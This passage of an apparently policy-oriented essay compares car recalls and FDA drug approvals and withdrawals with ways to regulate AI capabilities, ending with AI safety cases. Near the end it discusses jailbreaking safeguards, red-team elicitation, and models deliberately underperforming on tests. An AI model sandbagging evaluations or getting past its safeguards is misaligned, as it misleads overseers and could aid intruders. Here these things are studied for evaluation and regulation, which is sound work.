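NHTSA's inquiry into how FSD copes with sun glare and fog has also been slow. The agency opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026. By then it had linked nine incidents to the problem, one of them fatal, and was examining six more crashes, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reported that the inquiry covers about 3.2 million vehicles. FSD has remained available throughout. The agency was still requesting data in July 2026, according to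 its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

If the dispute reached a court, nine incidents among 3.2 million vehicles would look like very few next to the 436 broken wheels. But cars with the same cameras and software will probably all miss the same hazard in the same light, whereas a wheel can break because of a flaw in that wheel alone. Tesla could argue that its drivers should have been watching the road, but that defence would be weak under the 1975 decision because an inattentive driver is about as foreseeable as an owner who overloads a truck.

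NHTSA needs far less evidence to start looking at a problem. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), in October 2026 the agency began reviewing a complaint that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. The complainant had supplied three video links.

### Removing a feature and adding a safeguard

Most disputes never reach a court, because the carmaker agrees to a recall. Tesla's "rolling stop" is a clear example of a regulator removing a single feature. An early version of FSD could drive through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour if the roads had low speed limits and it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. NHTSA met with Tesla twice about the feature in January 2022, and Tesla agreed to disable it by software update in all 53,822 cars that had it. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the feature had caused.

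NHTSA didn't need crash statistics, because Tesla's rolling-stop feature did something illegal by design. The remedy was also easy to check, since a car either stops at the sign or doesn't. Few AI capabilities have a boundary this clear, and the boundaries of driving features may be getting less clear. Tesla's current system is a neural network that learns from examples of human driving. If those examples include rolling stops, the network may learn them, and there might be no separate code to delete. The company can still impose a limit from outside the network, as it did with the 10 percent speed margin.

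The Autopilot recall of December 2023 was harder to evaluate because Tesla added a safeguard and left the feature in place. Autopilot is an older system that combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. NHTSA had spent two years examining roughly 1,000 crashes in which Autopilot was on, and concluded that it gave drivers a false sense of security. The agency raised its concerns in meetings that began in October 2023, as NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) recounts, and Tesla filed the recall eight weeks later. According to NHTSA, Tesla described the defect as controls that "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The company promised an update to better keep drivers' attention on the road.

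By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate is excellent, but it only measures installations, and NHTSA had opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the update worked. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reported that part of the remedy was optional and that owners could easily reverse it.

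NHTSA counted at least 20 crashes involving cars that had received Tesla's Autopilot recall update. This number alone doesn't show that the update failed, because nobody knows how many crashes the same cars would have had without it. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) describes a test that gives better evidence. NHTSA covered the camera that watches the driver and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The update may have helped when the camera had a clear view, but it apparently did nothing when drivers blocked the camera.

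Evidence about driver attention is often hard to use. After people filmed 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel, a US congressman asked NHTSA in September 2026 whether Tesla's monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). Two months later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described federal records so heavily redacted that the public could learn little from them. Outsiders need the missing details to tell whether a system that was on during a crash caused it.

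### The 40 percent that wasn't

In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot died in Florida when his car hit a truck. NHTSA investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. In its report, the agency compared the rate of crashes serious enough to set off an airbag before and after Tesla installed Autosteer. The rate had fallen by almost 40 percent, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. Tesla later cited this figure when defending Autopilot after another death.

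Quality Control Systems, a small statistics firm in Maryland, had to sue the government to get the data. In a 2019 report, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, the firm showed that only 5,714 of the 43,781 vehicles had complete mileage records from before and after Autosteer was installed. In those cars, the crash rate rose by 59 percent after installation.

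Missing mileage data can make an update appear to greatly reduce crashes when it has no effect. If 100 cars each drive 20,000 miles before an update and have four crashes in total, the true rate is 2 crashes per million miles. If half the cars have no recorded mileage but all four crashes are counted, the rate appears to be 4 per million. An update that changes nothing will then seem to have halved the crash rate, provided the mileage after it is fully recorded.

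The 59 percent increase isn't good evidence that Autosteer is dangerous, either. Only 13 percent of the cars had complete records, and they weren't a random sample, as Tesla pointed out. Even with perfect mileage data, the comparison could not have isolated Autosteer's effect. NHTSA compared cars before and after installation without checking whether drivers had Autosteer switched on, and Tesla had introduced automatic emergency braking to the same cars only months earlier. In 2018 the agency said it had made only a "cursory" comparison, to decide whether to investigate further, and had not assessed how well Autosteer worked.

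Tesla could have answered the question with a staggered release. It could have given Autosteer first to a random half of the eligible cars, kept all their other software the same, and recorded every car's mileage on the day the trial began. After some months, it could have compared airbag crashes per million miles in the two groups, counting all miles and not just those with Autosteer on, because drivers tend to switch such a feature on when the road is easy.

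The trial would have needed about 120 crashes in total, or 115 million miles of driving, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 40 percent drop from 1.3 crashes per million miles. If the 43,781 cars each covered 1,000 miles a month, they would have reached that mileage in under three months. A regulator could ask for the same design when a company wants to keep a disputed feature, with the feature turned off for a while in half the cars.

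### Tesla's evidence for Europe

Tesla's case to European regulators rests on far more data than NHTSA had in 2017. Its *Article 39* dashboard draws on nearly 2 billion miles that customers drove with FSD in 2025. On each type of road, major collisions were 40 to 69 percent less frequent with FSD than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic braking. They were 71 to 90 percent less frequent than in Teslas driven manually without those features.

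The smaller reduction is the relevant one, since EU law already requires new cars to have crash-avoidance technology. Even that figure may overstate the benefit. Tesla separates the results by road type but acknowledges that it couldn't adjust for traffic, weather or time of day, and that the figures are associations, not causal estimates. If people use FSD on quiet, dry afternoons and drive themselves in the rain, the software will look safer than it is.

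RDW also warns that the American and European versions of FSD are "NOT comparable", so most of Tesla's crash data come from software that Europeans won't get. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* argues that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond what the required technology already provides. This doesn't prove that there is no benefit, but Article 39 puts the burden of proof on the applicant.

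In June 2026 Reuters reported that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data, as ETSC noted. Popa reports that the company also asked for the safety file behind the European approval to be kept confidential. The Autosteer mistake became known only because a statistics firm sued for the data, which is a good reason to publish the file.

### Why safe miles are so expensive

Tesla's European engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries and reported no collisions due to the system's performance. This establishes little about safety, because the 3/n rule for the highest plausible failure rate after n trials without a failure applies to miles too. If failures happen at a rate of p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3, which is where the 3 in the rule comes from.

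If a system drives 793,000 miles without a collision, the 95% upper bound on its collision rate (3/n) is 3.8 per million miles. That is nearly three times the 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles that the Teslas in NHTSA's flawed study supposedly had before Autosteer. A system with the higher rate would still have had about a 5% chance of completing the European test without a collision.

Deaths are much rarer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, calculates how many miles of testing they would require. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. To cover that distance, a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles per hour for about 12 and a half years without killing anyone. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating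 the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the fleet would need to record nearly 100 deaths.

The table shows how many deaths human drivers would cause, at that 1.09 rate, over the distances in several driving records.

| Driving record | Miles | Deaths expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's engineering tests in Europe | 793,000 | 0.009 |
| Waymo's driverless cars, to January 2025 | 56.7 million | 0.6 |
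| Kalra and Paddock's minimum, with no deaths | 275 million | 3 |
| Tesla customers using FSD in 2025 | Nearly 2 billion | About 22 |

Large fleets have made the mileage problem more manageable than it looked in 2016. Tesla's customers drive 275 million miles in about seven weeks, so the company's main difficulty is now finding a fair comparison. The miles also have to come from the same software, and after each major update the older miles may no longer count.

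Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in several American cities, allow a cleaner comparison with human driving because they have no driver to switch the system off when the road gets difficult. A 2025 study led by Kristofer Kusano compared the fleet's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. The taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's staff wrote the study, and estimates of human crash rates depend on how many minor crashes go unreported, but neither is likely to account for a difference this large. The fleet has since driven more than twice the distance studied.

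The study could reach a conclusion so early because it counted injuries, which are far more common than deaths. A regulator who can't wait for 275 million miles should also count less serious but more common events, as long as they have similar causes to the serious ones. Hard braking is even more common, but counting it would miss cases where the car doesn't brake because it never detects a pedestrian.

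A good overall record can also hide a bad feature. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because the cars had driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal and puts children at risk. Nobody had to show that Waymo's cars were more dangerous than human drivers overall, and they almost certainly weren't. An average over millions of miles can be used to judge whether the cars should be on the road, but the school-bus violations had to be counted separately.

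### What an AI regulator can borrow

The 1975 wheel decision would suit AI well because it lets the government prove a defect without explaining the cause. Developers often can't say why a model did something harmful, and an official outside the company is even less likely to know. Under a similar rule, an official could show that the pump-controller tool had repeatedly written working attacks for people who weren't entitled to them. The company would then have to prove that those people had got past its safeguards in a way it could not have foreseen, which would rule out any trick already circulating on internet forums.

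Developers of hosted models can also run the trial that Tesla didn't, by giving a new feature to a random half of their users and comparing what happens. This should work well for accidents, such as a coding assistant deleting files it shouldn't, but it will work badly for break-ins, because the victims aren't the users and may not find out for months. A car crash leaves a wreck and usually a police report, and the odometer shows how far the car had gone. A developer can easily count requests to its model, but nobody has a reliable count of the attacks that followed.

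Article 39 would be harder to copy. Tesla has to show that its system is at least as safe as existing rules would make it, and those rules took years to write. A law requiring an AI capability to be "equivalently safe" would need a similar reference point, which most capabilities don't have.

The 3/n rule is less reliable when somebody is looking for the failure. If one phrasing in a million gets a model to write an attack it should refuse, a laboratory that tries 300,000 phrasings at random has only about a 26 percent chance of finding it, and ordinary users will almost never come across it. But an attacker who finds the phrasing can use it every time and share it with others, whereas nobody arranges for low sun to blind a car's cameras on every trip.

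Recalls also work better on cars because drivers have little reason to get around them. When Tesla disabled the rolling stop, its customers presumably didn't buy another car that had the feature. Attackers who lost the pump-controller tool would have a strong reason to switch to a rival.

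## How drug regulators approve and withdraw a single use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for specific uses, such as the first treatment of one kind of breast cancer in combination with one kind of chemotherapy. It can later withdraw one use while the drug stays on sale for the others. American law requires the drug's maker to prove that the drug is safe and effective for a use, both before and after it goes on sale, whereas the car-safety regulator must itself prove that a driving feature is defective.

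### What the maker has to show

Until 1962, a drug company only had to satisfy the FDA that its product was safe. Congress then required companies to show that their drugs were effective too. In a 1973 opinion (reproduced by FindLaw), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the FDA must refuse or withdraw approval if there is no "substantial evidence" that a drug works for its intended use.

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* defines "substantial evidence" as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including trials in patients, from which qualified experts could conclude that the drug does what its label claims. A well-controlled trial typically compares people who get the drug with similar people who don't. It usually counts as a success only if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5 percent chance of doing at least as well. According to the FDA's *Presentation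 by the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER)*, the agency generally requires two such trials, and a useless drug has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing both. The statute also lets the FDA accept one trial supported by other evidence.

Missing evidence counts against the maker, because the FDA must refuse a drug if the tests "do not show" that it is safe or if there is too little information to tell. The same statute uses "substantial evidence" in two senses, one of which is the much weaker standard that courts apply when they review an agency's findings.

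The burden of proof stays with the maker after approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose; oral and written testimony; burden of proof*, whoever contests a withdrawal has to establish that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA needs new information to reopen the question of effectiveness, but the maker loses if the evidence is then inconclusive.

The default favours the maker, because a drug stays approved until the FDA has given notice, offered a hearing and reached a decision. Only the health secretary can suspend an approval immediately, and only if there is an imminent hazard to public health.

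For serious diseases without good treatments, the FDA can grant "accelerated approval". The maker must show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, which is an early measurement (such as how long a tumour takes to grow) that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit such as longer life. The maker must then run further trials, and the FDA may withdraw the approval if they don't confirm the benefit. The FDA granted accelerated approval to Avastin for breast cancer and Makena for premature birth.

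### Avastin loses one cancer and keeps the rest

Genentech was already selling Avastin for other cancers when the FDA approved it for breast cancer in February 2008. The approval relied on a trial called E2100, which randomly assigned women whose cancer had spread to receive the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without Avastin. The median time before the cancer progressed was 5.5 months longer with Avastin, but the women who got it didn't live significantly longer. The FDA's outside advisers had voted 5 to 4 against approval, but the agency granted it on condition that two trials already under way confirmed the benefit.

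| Trial | Chemotherapy given with Avastin | Extra months before the cancer progressed (median) | Reduction in the risk of progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 | 52% |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.9 | 38% |
| RIBBON1, first group | A taxane or anthracycline | 1.2 | 36% |
| RIBBON1, second group | Capecitabine | 2.9 | 31% |

All of these effects were statistically significant, so Avastin was probably slowing the cancer. The head of the FDA's cancer drug office still recommended withdrawal. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) explains that the new gains were much smaller than in E2100, that no trial had shown longer survival, and that Avastin had caused the deaths of about 1 percent of patients in the breast cancer trials. The memo doesn't say how many extra months would have been enough, so that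 remained open to dispute.

E2100 may have exaggerated the benefit because the researchers stopped it early, after 65 percent of the planned events. Stopping a trial when the results look good makes it more likely that chance has inflated them. Pazdur thought the smaller effects in the other trials, which ran almost to completion, could be closer to the truth.

Genentech asked to keep the approval while it ran another trial with paclitaxel, the drug used in E2100. Whether Avastin worked better with paclitaxel was a reasonable scientific question, since the confirmatory trials had combined it with other drugs. But Genentech had proposed those trials itself, and the FDA found no evidence that paclitaxel made a difference. Patients and families testified that Avastin had helped. Pazdur accepted that some women might benefit, but nobody could identify them in advance.

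The case also depended on a small difference in wording. According to the FDA's *Proposal To Withdraw Approval for the Breast Cancer Indication for Bevacizumab; Hearing* (2011), the statute allowed withdrawal if evidence demonstrated that the drug "is not safe or effective", while the FDA's regulation allowed it if evidence demonstrated that the drug "is not shown to be" safe or effective. The statute's wording requires the agency to prove that the drug fails, whereas the regulation's only requires it to point out that nobody has proved that the drug works. The FDA used the regulation's wording for the hearing.

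After that hearing in June 2011, the advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, The ASCO Post reported. The FDA's commissioner withdrew approval for the breast cancer use on November 18, two years after Genentech submitted the trial results. The decision did not affect Avastin's other uses (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*).

American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a use the FDA hasn't approved, so they could still prescribe Avastin for breast cancer after the FDA withdrew its approval for that use. Genentech, however, could no longer promote it for that use. Withdrawing approval for one use of a drug is closer to a rule about how an AI may be used than to disabling one of its capabilities.

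### Makena stays on sale for years after its trial fails

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. In the first trial, 37 percent of the 310 women who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of the 153 who received a placebo. When planning the trial, the researchers had expected 37 percent of the placebo group to give birth early, which is the rate the treated group turned out to have. The difference therefore came from an unusually high rate of early births in the placebo group.

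The trial didn't show that the babies were healthier, either. The FDA granted accelerated approval in February 2011 because babies born later in pregnancy are usually healthier, and it required a second trial to check whether the drug made babies healthier.

The second trial enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries between 2009 and 2018. In the Makena group, 23 percent of women gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 22 percent in the placebo group. Among the babies, 5.4 percent in the Makena group died or had a serious complication, compared with 5.2 percent in the placebo group. Makena had failed to improve babies' health or to reduce births before 37 weeks, the surrogate endpoint on which it had been approved.

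In October 2019, the FDA's advisers agreed 16 to 0 that the trial of Makena, a drug for preterm birth, hadn't confirmed its benefit, but they split 9 to 7 over withdrawing it (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later. The FDA granted the company a hearing in August 2021, held it in October 2022, and ended the approval on April 6, 2023 (FDA, 2023). Makena stayed on the market for almost three and a half years after the advisers voted.

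By the time of the hearing, the Swiss company Covis owned Makena. Covis agreed that the second trial hadn't confirmed the benefit, but argued that the women in it were at lower risk than those in the first. The two groups did differ. For example, 59 percent of the women in the first trial were Black, compared with 7 percent in the second. But the FDA found that Makena hadn't worked better for higher-risk women in either trial.

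Covis also looked for a group of women who had benefited. The FDA objected in its *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER’s Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) that Covis had chosen one such group partly by how often women on the placebo gave birth early at each trial site. This can make a useless drug look effective, because the treated group will tend to look better by comparison at sites where the placebo group happened to do badly.

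The advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale while Covis ran another trial, even though several of them didn't think anyone had shown that it was useless. Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, quotes one of them, Dr. Ellenberg: "I think we're basically back to square zero". If the FDA had carried the burden of proof, Makena could have stayed on the market because of that uncertainty.

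Another trial would probably have taken more than ten years. Covis thought the trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on sale. The FDA thought the opposite, because a woman who can get the drug from her doctor has little reason to risk a placebo. The patient representative on the committee agreed with the FDA, saying that if Makena were on the market she "would find a way to get it". One adviser, however, worried that women would be reluctant to join a trial of a drug that the FDA had withdrawn.

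The Avastin case moved faster largely because its confirmatory trials were nearly finished. Genentech submitted their results 21 months after approval, while Makena's trial ran for seven years after that drug's approval. Congress changed some of the withdrawal procedures in December 2022, but the changes didn't apply to cases already under way.

### Ephedra: when the government has to prove the danger

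A company doesn't need to prove that a dietary supplement works before selling it. If the FDA wants to remove one as dangerous, the government has the burden of proof "on each element" of the case, and the court decides the issue afresh, according to the statute's text on OpenJurist.

Ephedra is a plant that contains the stimulant ephedrine. Americans took it in supplements to lose weight, gain energy or improve at sports. The FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) describes how the agency responded to reports of serious illnesses and deaths. In June 1997 the agency proposed to ban products with 8 milligrams or more per serving and to tell users to stop after seven days. Two years later, Congress's investigators agreed that ephedra could be dangerous but criticised the FDA for basing these limits on individual reports. The FDA withdrew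 the limits in 2000.

Individual reports are weak evidence because some people who take a popular supplement will have heart attacks anyway. In 2001 the health department's inspector general found that such reporting systems also typically detect only a small proportion of cases. The FDA was trying to meet its burden of proof with these reports, while manufacturers had no legal duty to pass on the complaints they received.

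In February 2003 Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher, died of heatstroke after taking ephedra. The FDA banned ephedra supplements a year later, but it relied mainly on what scientists knew about ephedrine rather than on his death. Ephedrine raises blood pressure and heart rate, and sustained high blood pressure causes strokes and heart attacks. The best-supported benefit was modest, short-term weight loss.

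The agency interpreted "unreasonable risk" to mean that the risks outweighed the benefits, so even a fairly small risk of serious injury could be unreasonable if the product did little good. As in the benzene case, the government had the burden of proof, but it had to prove only a risk, not that ephedra had injured any particular person.

Nutraceutical, which sold a product with a recommended dose of less than 10 milligrams a day, challenged the ban. Its best argument was the low dose, because much of the evidence concerned higher doses. A federal judge in Utah ruled for the company (Casemine), but in August 2006 an appeals court upheld the ban for every dose. It held that the FDA had met its burden by a preponderance of the evidence (New Hope Network, 2006). When Nutraceutical asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*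 defended the appeals court's ruling, and the Court declined to hear the case in 2007.

The FDA took nearly seven years to get from its first proposal to a ban on supplements containing ephedrine, and over two more to win the appeal. Ephedrine was also an ingredient in some over-the-counter medicines, whose makers had to meet the standards for drugs, so the burden of proof depended on whether a company sold the chemical as a medicine or a supplement.

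### A wristband that estimates blood pressure

Software companies can also benefit from choosing the right regulatory category. WHOOP sells a wristband that tracks sleep and exercise. In 2025 it added Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that estimates users' blood pressure each day. American law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, but exempts software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle.

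In July 2025 the FDA sent WHOOP a warning letter about one feature of its wristband, which estimates blood pressure. The agency said WHOOP was selling the feature without authorisation. It considered the feature a medical device because estimating blood pressure is so closely tied to diagnosing high and low blood pressure. It also said that a wrong estimate could have serious consequences. For example, somebody with dangerously high blood pressure might see a normal figure and put off seeing a doctor. The FDA had no such objection to the wristband's heart-rhythm feature, which it had already cleared.

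WHOOP kept offering the feature and replied that the estimate was for wellness, not diagnosis. It pointed out that breathing rate and heart rate variability also have medical uses, yet companies show them to customers as wellness information. This was a fair point about consistency, but it didn't show that the blood-pressure estimates were accurate.

In January 2026 the FDA issued guidance that allows wearables sold as wellness products to estimate blood pressure. Makers can't present the estimates as a diagnosis or a substitute for a medical device, and they must validate any figures that look like clinical readings. The guidance removed much of the agency's objection to features like WHOOP's before any court had ruled on the original warning.

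WHOOP and the agency had mostly argued about whether the feature was a medical device or a wellness product. WHOOP had to show that a medical device was accurate enough before selling it, but could sell a wellness product without asking.

### Thalidomide and the drugs that came late

Thalidomide is the strongest historical case for making drug companies prove that a drug is safe before they sell it. The sedative caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had very few cases because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept refusing to approve the drug without better evidence that it was safe.

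Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law, before companies had to prove that their drugs worked. The scandal helped persuade Congress to add that requirement in the 1962 amendments, but it is good evidence only for requiring proof of safety, because a trial showing that thalidomide helped people sleep would not have protected anyone.

Requiring proof of effectiveness also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 amendments, and he concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless. The decline had also begun before the amendments, so they probably didn't cause all of it. But people who die waiting for a drug are much harder to count than people a drug injures, which gives regulators a reason to be too cautious.

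The heart drug practolol illustrates both mistakes. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it would save 10,000 American lives a year if doctors there could prescribe it, as British doctors could. Practolol then turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdomens, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Related drugs without those effects later proved to save lives after heart attacks. American patients had avoided a harmful drug but waited longer for a good treatment.

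### A different standard for each disease

Many of these arguments assume that one standard should apply to every drug. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat challenge this in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). They use US data on the death and disability each disease causes to estimate how much patients lose when regulators reject a drug that works. They weigh that loss against the side effects patients suffer when regulators approve a drug that doesn't work, then look for the trial size and false-positive rate that minimise the expected harm.

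Drug trials conventionally allow a false-positive rate of 2.5 percent. "Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" calculates that this is far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly. It puts the best rate between 23.9 and 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2 and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

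Accepting a false-positive rate as high as 25 percent can make sense, as an invented example shows. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs for a deadly disease and half of them work. Each trial is large enough that, at the conventional threshold, it has a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works.

| False-positive rate allowed | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | About 13 | 50 |
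| 25% | 125 | About 3 |

Under the looser standard, regulators approve about 112 more drugs that don't work and about 47 more that do. This is worthwhile if rejecting a working drug does at least 2.4 times as much harm as approving a useless one, which is easy to believe when patients have no other treatment to try.

The answer depends heavily on how many of the drugs work. If only 1 in 10 does, the looser standard approves about 202 more useless drugs and between 9 and 10 more that work. The looser standard is then justified only if rejecting a working drug is at least about 21 times as harmful as approving a useless one. A regulator using this method therefore needs a good estimate of the success rate before the trial, as well as of the disease's severity.

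The Makena case suggests that the standard for approval should also depend on how quickly the regulator can withdraw a drug. A wrongful approval does more harm if removing a useless drug takes years than if the regulator can act as soon as a trial fails. Faster withdrawal would justify a looser standard for approval, so the two should be designed together.

### A general model has no label

When the FDA judged Avastin for breast cancer, it knew which patients would take the drug, with which chemotherapy, and what the trial would measure. A general AI model has no such defined use. The same model might draft letters, plan a holiday and find a flaw in a pump controller, so people who want drug-style approval for AI first have to say which uses a developer should prove the model safe and effective for.

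A single capability can have that kind of description. The label for the pump-controller tool might read "helps engineers at water utilities find and repair flaws in the controllers they operate". A trial could give the tool to a randomly chosen half of a group of utilities, plant the same flaws in test copies of every utility's controllers, and count how many each utility repaired within 30 days. This would provide good evidence of effectiveness in months instead of years.

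A trial of engineers would be poor evidence of the tool's safety, because its worst harms would come from intruders, who wouldn't be in the trial. Avastin's side effects harmed the same women it was supposed to help, so one trial could measure both benefit and harm. For the tool, the regulator would need a second trial to measure the risk from intruders, with its own endpoint, such as how many novices take over a mock pumping station. Antibiotics are a better comparison than cancer drugs, because the resistance they cause can harm people who never took them.

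A label also does little if anyone can ignore it. Patients need a doctor and a pharmacist to get Avastin, and doctors may still prescribe it for uses the FDA hasn't approved. A company that hosts a model can vet its users, which is roughly like requiring a prescription, but once it publishes the weights, nobody checks what people want them for.

Most tests of dangerous AI capabilities measure surrogate endpoints. Writing a working exploit in a laboratory is an early sign that a model might help a criminal break into a company, much as slower tumour growth was for Avastin prolonging life. The drug cases are a good reason to check whether success on a test predicts real harm. AI tests could also miss a danger, since a model may fail one and still help an intruder who is skilled enough to complete the steps it can't.

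Accelerated approval is the part of drug law that would transfer best to AI. A regulator could allow a capability on the strength of laboratory tests, provided the developer had already started a trial of what happens in real use. Starting early matters because a comparison group is hard to find once everyone can get the product, as happened with Makena. The developer should also have to name the endpoint before it sees the results. Otherwise it could search the data for a group in which the product seemed to work, as Covis did.

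The trial would have to be much shorter than Makena's, which took nine years. Makena's active ingredient stayed the same throughout, while an AI developer would replace its model many times in that period.

Like supplement makers, developers would also have an incentive to choose an easier category. If a "security tool" needed approval and a "coding assistant" didn't, the company behind the pump-controller tool would probably call it a coding assistant. A regulator would have to look at what the software can do as well as what the company says it is for.

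## How an AI developer shows that a capability is safe enough

A drug company with the burden of proof knows roughly what it has to submit, usually two well-controlled trials. AI developers have no comparable standard. The closest equivalent is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases emerged in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown safety by following design rules, and critics thought this gave companies little reason to look for hazards the rules didn't cover.

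### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective states what "safe enough" means, for example a limit on the probability of some disaster. The argument explains why the system meets the objective, and the evidence supports the argument. The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the system and which safeguards are running. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so the developer has the burden of proof.

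Besides reporting which tests a system passed, the developer has to explain why passing them means the system is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketch such an argument for an AI assistant open to anyone with a free account. They set the limit at a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Showing from experience alone that the risk is below this limit would take about 30 million years without such an event, by the 3/n rule. The developer therefore has to argue indirectly, for instance by showing that the model lacks a skill an attacker would need.

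The scope also determines when the case lapses. In the same sketch, the developer allows for the improvement expected over a year from better prompts and from software built around the model. Once the system has improved by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

Critics of safety cases say they can give false assurance, because a good one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

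### Two arguments for the pump-controller tool

Suppose the company behind the pump-controller tool wants to offer it to the public as a hosted service for a year. The regulator will allow this if the tool adds no more than two successful attacks on small water utilities. Without safeguards, it would add 10, as in the earlier example. (These numbers are also illustrative.) The company could argue that the tool can't give intruders that much help, or that its safeguards will stop most intruders from getting that help.

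| | The tool can't do it | The safeguards are good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Intruders do hardly better with the tool than without it | At least nine in ten intruders who try to use the tool get no help from it |
| Evidence | Trials with novices, and tests of the model with its filters off | Paid testers' attempts to get past the safeguards, and records of how quickly staff fixed the gaps |
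| Lapses if | The company changes the model, or somebody finds a better way to use it | A way around the safeguards stays open too long, or somebody steals the weights |

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls the first kind an "inability argument" and breaks it into steps. A red team (testers who play the attacker) lists the ways somebody could cause the harm. It then designs simpler tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't do the harmful ones. The developer trains the model on the simpler tasks and shows that it still fails. The developer also has to show that this training would have brought out the skill if the model had it, that the model won't acquire the skill while it is deployed, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers.

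The pump-controller tool would probably fail this test. It is designed to find flaws, and novices in the regulator's trial got somewhat further with it than without it. The company would have to rely on its safeguards.

### Where the arguments break

An inability argument is only as good as the testers' effort to get the model to do its best, which researchers call elicitation. Even if a model fails to take over a mock pumping station in all 60 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 5 percent. At that rate, an intruder who tried 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Testers can partly account for this by measuring whether a model succeeds within a set number of attempts, as OpenAI did when it gave its models 12 attempts at hacking challenges.

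Developers sometimes get elicitation wrong. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its safety policy, and in an October 2024 entry it admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

Outside testers had a different problem with ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the product apparently changed while the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing it. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of working through a long series of steps, and it scored below an older model on some tests. Those scores alone would have made the product look less capable than it was.

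A model might also do badly on tests on purpose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has staff work around this behaviour or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Even when a model doesn't underperform deliberately, OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what people will eventually get out of it.

A different weakness of the safeguards argument is that testers may be less persistent than attackers. For ChatGPT agent, two virologists spent about 10 hours trying to get dangerous help, and seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse. Real users will collectively spend far longer. The worst thing they can find is a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets past all the safeguards.

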